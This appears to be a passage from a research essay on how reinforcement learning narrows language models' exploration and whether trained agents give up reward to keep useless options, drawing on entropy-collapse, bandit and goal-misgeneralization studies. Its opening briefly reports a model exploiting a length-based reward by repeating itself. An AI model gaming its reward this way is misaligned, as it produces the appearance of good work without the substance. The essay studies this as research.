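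An objective meant to reward exploration can also end up rewarding something else. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) rewarded language models for longer reasoning so that they would explore more within a single response. When the accompanying penalty for repetition was too weak, a model could get the reward by repeating itself.

### How reinforcement learning narrows language models

Entropy usually falls when developers train language models by reinforcement learning without a method to preserve it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, call this entropy collapse. They found that entropy dropped sharply early in training and that performance levelled off as it ran out. Their results fit the formula

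R = −a · e^H + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that they estimate from the training run. When entropy reaches 0, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a.

The experiments covered 11 models, according to Leon Ericsson's blog summary (2025). After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gains.

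Entropy falls when an update reinforces something the model was already likely to write, and rises when an update reinforces something unlikely. A trained language model's most likely words are often good ones, so most updates make it more predictable. Cui and colleagues restrained the updates for the small share of tokens that contributed most to the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a training library's documentation of the method, one version kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary training did. Average scores on seven maths tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for a smaller model and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for a larger one. Ordinary training had apparently discarded some alternatives that were worth exploring.

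Later work disputes the details more than the fall in entropy itself. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the fall mainly to tokens that did better than expected, and finds that the variety of the training data also matters. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues estimate changes in entropy from an unreasonable assumption, and that their remedy may suppress tokens useful for exploration. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a tool-using search agent whose entropy also collapsed, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, as it stopped exploring, though this was a single run.

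Another way to measure the narrowing is to give a model many attempts at each problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models this way before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On one maths test, a large model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9 per cent more problems before this training than after it.

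The objective helps explain this result, because it scores the average single attempt. A model that solves a hard problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training cuts its success rate to 0.01 per cent, that chance falls to about 2.5 per cent, but its average score on the problem falls by less than 0.01. A small improvement on easier problems outweighs this drop in the average score.

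Lower entropy is only part of the cause. Yue and colleagues made the trained models' outputs more random until their entropy matched the original models'. This helped slightly, but the trained models still solved fewer problems than the originals when both had many attempts.

A better training scheme can avoid the narrowing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a scheme that raised success both on a single attempt and across 256 attempts. It added guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit, then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model had picked up. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's responses can widen the range of problems a model solves, so the newer result doesn't show that a reward for right answers would avoid the narrowing by itself.

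The training data also affect when a model considers alternatives. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models that had learned from a mixture of direct reasoning and reasoning that goes back to check earlier steps. Which kind they used depended more on irrelevant wording than on the structure of the problem. For example, responses that began with "Okay" or "Alright" tended to include much more checking. By default, the models checked too much on factual questions, where checking hurt performance, and too little on unusual arithmetic, where it would have helped.

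### Why narrower outputs do not mean a weaker wish for options

Entropy measures how much an agent's choices vary, not how many options those choices keep open. A player that always rescues a threatened door has an entropy of 0 and keeps as many options as it can. A travel assistant that always books hotels in three cities is likewise completely predictable, even though it keeps three options open.

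A player can also keep options open without wanting them. A player that picks one of the three rooms at random for every click has the highest possible entropy. Any particular door has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of going unvisited for the next 15 clicks, so this player will usually keep all three doors for the whole game. If training then makes it settle in one room, the other doors will vanish, but training won't have weakened a preference for open doors, because the player never had one.

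Falling entropy can even protect a liking for options, since a habit is slow to change when the agent rarely tries the alternative.

In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, each of the 256 attempts started afresh, and the model never saw the others or chose between them. The alternatives that disappeared were therefore not options for the model. It lost some of the ways it might have solved a problem, but that is little evidence of whether it would give up reward to keep several ways available. Testing that requires an experiment, as described earlier, in which keeping options open reduces the agent's reward. An agent with no entropy left can still respond sensibly in such an experiment, by always saving a door from disappearing when many clicks remain and always letting it disappear when only one does.

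## What trained agents do when keeping options costs reward

A direct test of the three views would check whether a trained agent gives up reward to keep an option it has learned is worthless. Nobody appears to have published such a test. But researchers have measured how closely trained agents approach the best possible balance between trying things and using what they have already learned. They have also seen agents keep collecting things they could no longer use.

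### How close trained agents come to the best balance

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks with memory on a bandit task with two slot machines. Each game lasted 20 pulls. The payoffs changed from game to game, so the network had to learn each time which machine was better.

Pulling the machine that looks worse gives up some reward on average on that pull, but teaches the agent something about the machine. Suppose the agent knows that machine A pays 1 point 60 per cent of the time, while machine B's chance of paying 1 point could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with every value equally likely. With four pulls left, an agent that tries B and then chooses sensibly can expect 2.433 points, compared with 2.4 from A alone. With three pulls left, the figures are 1.783 and 1.8. The agent should therefore try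 B with four pulls left, but pull only A with three. An agent that also valued the information for its own sake, at 0.02 points, would still try B with three pulls left and lose 0.017 points on average.

Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal policy, the one that earns the most on average. They trained ten networks on each of four versions of the game and compared each network with that policy over 500 games. They scored each pull by its expected payoff rather than its actual payoff, which removed much of the luck from the comparison. The networks' earnings were so close to the optimal policy's that Mikulik and colleagues call the two kinds of agent "virtually indistinguishable". The networks differed from one another early in training, but by the end they all behaved in much the same way.

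This is good evidence that training can leave an agent with no excess curiosity that would lose it much reward, but it can't rule out a slight excess. In the version where each machine's chance of paying was equally likely to take any value, random pulls earn 10 points a game on average, and always choosing the better machine would earn 13.3. An occasional loss of 0.017 points would hardly show up in such totals. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about rescuing doors, because both machines stayed available for the whole game without the agents having to give anything up.

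Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of agent remember. In some of their other tasks, the agent predicts the next flip of a biased coin. The best prediction depends only on how many heads and tails have come up, so an ideal agent can forget their order. The trained networks seem to have remembered more than they needed, and Mikulik and colleagues point out that nothing in training rewarded a smaller memory. If they are right, training removed wasteful choices because they lowered the score, but left the extra memory because it had no effect on the score.

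They expect the close match only when the network can represent the best policy and training reaches it. Both conditions are more likely to hold with two machines and 20 pulls than in most tasks people care about.

### Bigger games leave a bigger gap

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained networks on games with up to 50 machines and 500 pulls. They compared them with several fixed rules. One was the Gittins index, which scores each machine by what it has paid so far and by what the agent might gain from learning more about it. Always pulling the machine with the highest index is the best possible policy in an endless game with discounted rewards. Another rule, UCB1, gives each machine the score

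average payoff + c√(2 ln t / T)

where t is the number of pulls so far, T is the number of times the agent has pulled that machine, and c sets the size of the bonus. UCB1 thus has a built-in liking for machines it has rarely tried. A greedy rule has no such bonus and always pulls the machine that has looked best so far. The table shows average points per game.

| Game | Random | Greedy | UCB1 | Gittins index | Trained network |
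|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 machines, 10 pulls | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 74.8 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 machines, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 78.0 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 machines, 500 pulls | 249.8 | 380.6 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 402.8 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the shortest games, the network did slightly better than the Gittins index. This is possible because the index assumes that the game will go on. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) explains that a trained network can do better in a short game by settling on a machine sooner. An agent that wants information only for the reward it brings should do exactly this. People in the door games, by contrast, were still changing rooms in their last few clicks. (Mikulik and colleagues used the Gittins index to calculate their best policy, so that policy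 may itself explore slightly too much for a game of 20 pulls.)

In the largest game, the network earned 5 per cent less than the index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the index's choices, and this copy did as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better policy, but reinforcement learning had not found it. We can't tell from the totals whether the network trained by reinforcement learning tried too many machines or too few.

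UCB1, a simple rule with a built-in bonus for the unfamiliar, also beat the network, which was trained only on reward, by 18.7 points in that game. This fits the view that a drive can help a limited agent. But Duan and colleagues chose the best value of c separately for each size of game, much as the outer searches described earlier chose the best weight for novelty. The bonus for a machine also shrinks each time the agent tries it, so it reflects what the agent knows better than a constant liking would.

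They found a similar pattern in tasks where the agent's actions also change its situation. The network beat every fixed method over 10 rounds (156.2 points to the next best's 150.2) but fell behind the best of them over 100 (1,913.7 to 1,973.9). *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports that a network trained on two machines beat UCB and posterior sampling but not the Gittins index. So not every trained network achieves the close match that Mikulik and colleagues found.

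The match also depends on the training objective. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), ordinary meta-training produces agents that maximize only average reward and treat unfamiliar odds as known. The paper describes modified training that makes agents sensitive to risk and to their own ignorance. An agent trained to avoid unknown odds might well give up reward to keep a familiar option.

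### Keys that open nothing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. A key earns nothing by itself, but it lets the agent open whichever chest it reaches later, so it is in effect a stored option. The number of chests the agent can open is

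min(keys collected, chests in the maze)

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to open a chest. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

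In the test, the agent kept a habit from training that was no longer useful. But the experiment doesn't show that the habit can survive training that penalises it. No training maze had contained spare keys, so gathering too many had never lowered the agent's score, and its parameters did not change during the test. The agent may also not have learned that spare keys were worthless, because training had never required it to compare the number of keys with the number of chests.

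It is also unclear whether the agent valued the keys or just had a habit of moving towards them. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that an agent's habits can differ from what it values. They trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end. The agent had a policy that chose its actions and a critic that predicted future reward and guided the policy's training. The critic predicted the most reward beside the wall, whether or not the coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. An agent could likewise keep collecting keys even if its critic had never assigned them a high value, and a researcher who looked only at the critic would miss the habit.

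### Training with some useless keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a version of the keys task in which collecting too many keys could lower the training score. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. Each game ended when the agent had opened as many chests as it could, or after 128 steps. With ordinary training, agents kept collecting too many keys unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes had more keys than chests.

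This comes closest to testing whether the habit survives a penalty, but the penalty was often small. The agent loses only time by collecting a spare key. Each step of delay reduced the value of a chest by 0.1 per cent, so a detour of 40 steps before the first chest reduced the agent's reward for the maze by about 4 per cent. If 1 per cent of the mazes had spare keys, that detour would lower the average score by about a thousandth of a point, out of nearly 3. The agent lost much more if the detour made it run out of time with a chest still locked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used a bonus for varied behaviour that was ten times as large as in their cheese mazes, and such a bonus tends to preserve habits that lose little reward.

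The agent's input showed every key and chest in the maze, so it had enough information to tell when a key was useless. It did not learn to use that information when few mazes had spare keys.

Some habits take more contrary experience to prevent than others. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in only 2 per cent of the training levels. In one of their mazes, the cheese could lie anywhere in a region at the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large. The size of the loss can't fully explain this difference, since an agent that misses the cheese loses the whole reward.

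Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried their automatic search for revealing mazes, which relies on the best possible score for each maze. In one version, they estimated that score from the highest one the agent had ever reached in the maze. Agents rarely reach a high score by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimate stayed too low and the search missed much of the waste. The most flexible form of the search then did worse than ordinary training. When they instead calculated the best score by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests, the same form prevented the habit at every nonzero share of spare-key mazes they tried. This supports the third view, because the search removed the waste reliably only when it could measure the waste.

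Overly one-sided training can cause the opposite problem. Agents that trained only in mazes with spare keys did worse than the others in mazes where keys were scarce, perhaps because they had never learned how much a key can be worth.

All these agents started from scratch. Ordinary training kept the same mixture of mazes throughout, while the automatic search changed the mixture during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not first train agents only in mazes where every key is useful and then move them to mazes with useless keys, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly an agent with a settled habit would change. It might take much longer, since the basic policy gradient method is slow to weaken anything the agent does almost every time, or it might change quickly because it can already find its way around a maze.

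### Language models settle too early

Studies of language models on bandit tasks have mostly found that the models explore too little. *When Greedy Wins* (2025), citing Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) and Schmied and colleagues (2025), describes models that stick with rewards they have already found and neglect the alternatives. Some prompts made GPT-4 explore better, but most models still explored too little.

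Greedy play can lose far more points than a few needless tries would. For example, one machine might pay 1 point 60 per cent of the time, and another 1 point 40 per cent of the time. A greedy player tries each once and then always pulls the one with the higher average. In 16 per cent of games, the better machine fails on its only try and the worse one pays. The worse machine's average then stays above zero, so the player never returns to the better one and loses about 20 points over 100 pulls.

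*When Greedy Wins* then trains language models on these tasks, either by having them copy an expert player's choices or by reinforcement learning. Both methods improved the models' results, although the paper's title says an "exploitation bias" emerged. These findings date from 2024 and 2025, and models have become much more capable since, so current ones may explore better.

A greedy language model may still be willing to hold spare options. The machines in a bandit task stay available even when the player ignores them, so the task doesn't test that willingness. In the door game, a greedy player would let the other doors vanish. But a travel assistant could avoid unfamiliar hotels and still hold rooms in three cities, since holding them takes no exploration.

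Nobody seems to have published a test of how language models play the door game, or of whether they will give up reward to choose for themselves between equally good options. It is less clear whether anyone has tested language models on keeping resources they can't use.

An existing method uses a language model's choices to estimate how much it would pay for a particular feature. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens, Goethals and colleagues applied it to language models acting as travel assistants. They used a standard economic model in which the probability of choosing a room depends on a weighted sum of its features. If a view adds 0.5 to the sum and each extra dollar subtracts 0.01, the implied price of a view is 0.5/0.01, or $50. Larger models' choices implied meaningful prices, though these differed systematically from human ones for some features.

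The same calculation would show how much a model will pay for free cancellation. The model should pay extra only if the client's plans might change. When the plans are fixed, experimenters would need to make that very clear, or the model might pay because it doubted the client. They would also need to vary the order of the choices, because earlier work cited in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions can depend on the order of the options.

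### Copied from people or learned from reward

If a language model did give up reward to keep useless options, it might have copied the habit from people. Its training text includes a lot of advice to keep one's options open, written by people who accept losses to do so themselves. Reinforcement learning could also have produced the habit, if keeping spare options had often led to higher scores.

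An experimenter could test whether the habit comes from text or from rewards by giving a model the same test before and after reinforcement learning. If the model already gives up reward to keep options open before that training, the habit probably came from text. The experimenter could then train one copy of the model on tasks where spare options help and another on similar tasks where they don't. If only the first copy starts giving up more reward to keep options open, the training rewards are responsible. The door game would need a new story and new payoffs, since the model's training text may include Shin and Ariely's results.

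A model that learns to match an expert's choices will also copy any excess exploration by the expert, because its score depends on the match and not on what the choices earn.

The agents in the keys experiments learned from reward alone, with no human text, so an agent doesn't have to copy people to develop a habit of collecting options it can't use.

### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would train agents in a game where keeping options open raises reward, then change the game so that the options are worthless and keeping them lowers reward, and track how much reward the agents still give up as training continues. The earlier two-room game, in which a rescue protects an average of 2.5 points for each click left, would work. Instead of using up a click, each rescue could deduct points, with the amount shown to the network on the screen and varied from game to game. In the first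 stage, a network playing well with four clicks left would make the rescue for any deduction up to 10 points.

In the second stage, the spare room becomes an exact copy of the current one, and a mark on its door shows this. Its option value is then zero, so any fee is wasted. The experimenter records the fee at which the network rescues the door half the time. For an agent with the 4-point liking for open doors described earlier, that fee would be 4 points. Because the network outputs the probability of each action, the experimenter can find this fee from a saved copy of the network without playing thousands of games.

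The first measurement, taken before any second-stage training, would repeat the keys-and-chests test. The later measurements would be new, showing whether the reward given up to keep options open falls to zero or levels off above it, and how long that takes. A second group of networks should train with marked copies from the start, as Abdel Sadek's agents did with spare keys. If only the networks with earlier experience keep giving up reward, the cause is their earlier habit rather than the difficulty of the game.

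The experimenter would vary three things:

- The fees could range from a tenth of a point to several points, since small losses take longer to remove.
- Copies could appear in every game, or in one game in 10, 100 or 1,000.
- The cue could be a plain mark, or only the fact that the two rooms have paid the same so far, or nothing at all.

Without any cue, paying for a copy isn't always a mistake. If a share f of spare rooms are copies and the network can't tell which, it should pay up to

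(1 − f) × 2.5n

with n clicks left. With copies in half the games and four clicks left, this comes to 5 points. Only a higher price would suggest a liking for options.

The network must also have learned what the mark means. The experimenter could check this by putting the network in a room that gives no reward and offering it two others, a marked copy of that room and a room it has no information about. A network that has learned what the mark means will choose the unknown room. If it does, and still gives up reward to rescue copies, failure to learn the mark is no longer a good explanation.

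Training would have to run long enough for slow removal to show. If copies appeared in one game in 1,000, the basic method would need about 11 million updates to cut useless rescues from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, by the earlier one-parameter calculation. The network should also make some choices at random, because otherwise it might never let a copy go, and training would then include no examples of the result.

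### What each view predicts

The three views agree about some versions of this experiment, and those would not help to decide between them.

| Second stage of training | Training removes the drive | The drive lasts because it pays | The drive survives where its cost goes unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every spare room is a marked copy, and fees lower the score | Price falls to zero | Price falls to zero | Price falls to zero |
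| One game in 1,000 has a marked copy | Price falls to zero, slowly | Price falls if the mark is easy to use | Price stops falling well above zero |
| The network learns what the mark means, but no door ever closes | It refuses to pay when a copy is first threatened | It refuses if it can easily work out the copy's value | It pays as much as before |
| Fees don't count in the score | Price doesn't fall | Price doesn't fall | Price doesn't fall |

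If fees don't lower the score, even an agent that only maximizes its score has no reason to avoid them. In that case, the views differ only on how much real training leaves out of the score.

The version in which no door ever closes is more informative because the network learns that copies are worthless without ever being penalised for keeping one. If it estimates what each option will bring, it should let a copy close the first time one is threatened, whereas a network with only a habit of rescuing doors should still rescue the copy, because nothing in training has weakened that habit. Letting the copy close at once would be strong evidence against the third view, at least for games this similar to its training.

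Rare copies are harder to interpret because a slow fall in the price can look like no fall. Varying the fee helps distinguish the two. If training is removing the habit slowly, a fee ten times larger should make the price fall faster. If the price settles at the same level whatever the fee, something else is preserving the habit, such as parameters it shares with useful rescues.

If the drive to keep options open lasts because it helps agents earn more reward overall, networks with less memory should continue to give up more reward to keep a door open. Similarly, simulated birds that planned only a few steps ahead did better with a taste for novelty. But a small network might also give up more reward because it had learned badly. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter would train some networks with an added reward for each open door, then compare how much all the networks earned,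 excluding the added reward, in new games that mixed useful rooms with copies. If the added reward raised earnings for networks with little memory but not for those with plenty, it would be compensating for limited memory. If it never raised earnings, even for networks with the least memory, there would be little reason to think the drive lasts because it helps agents earn more.
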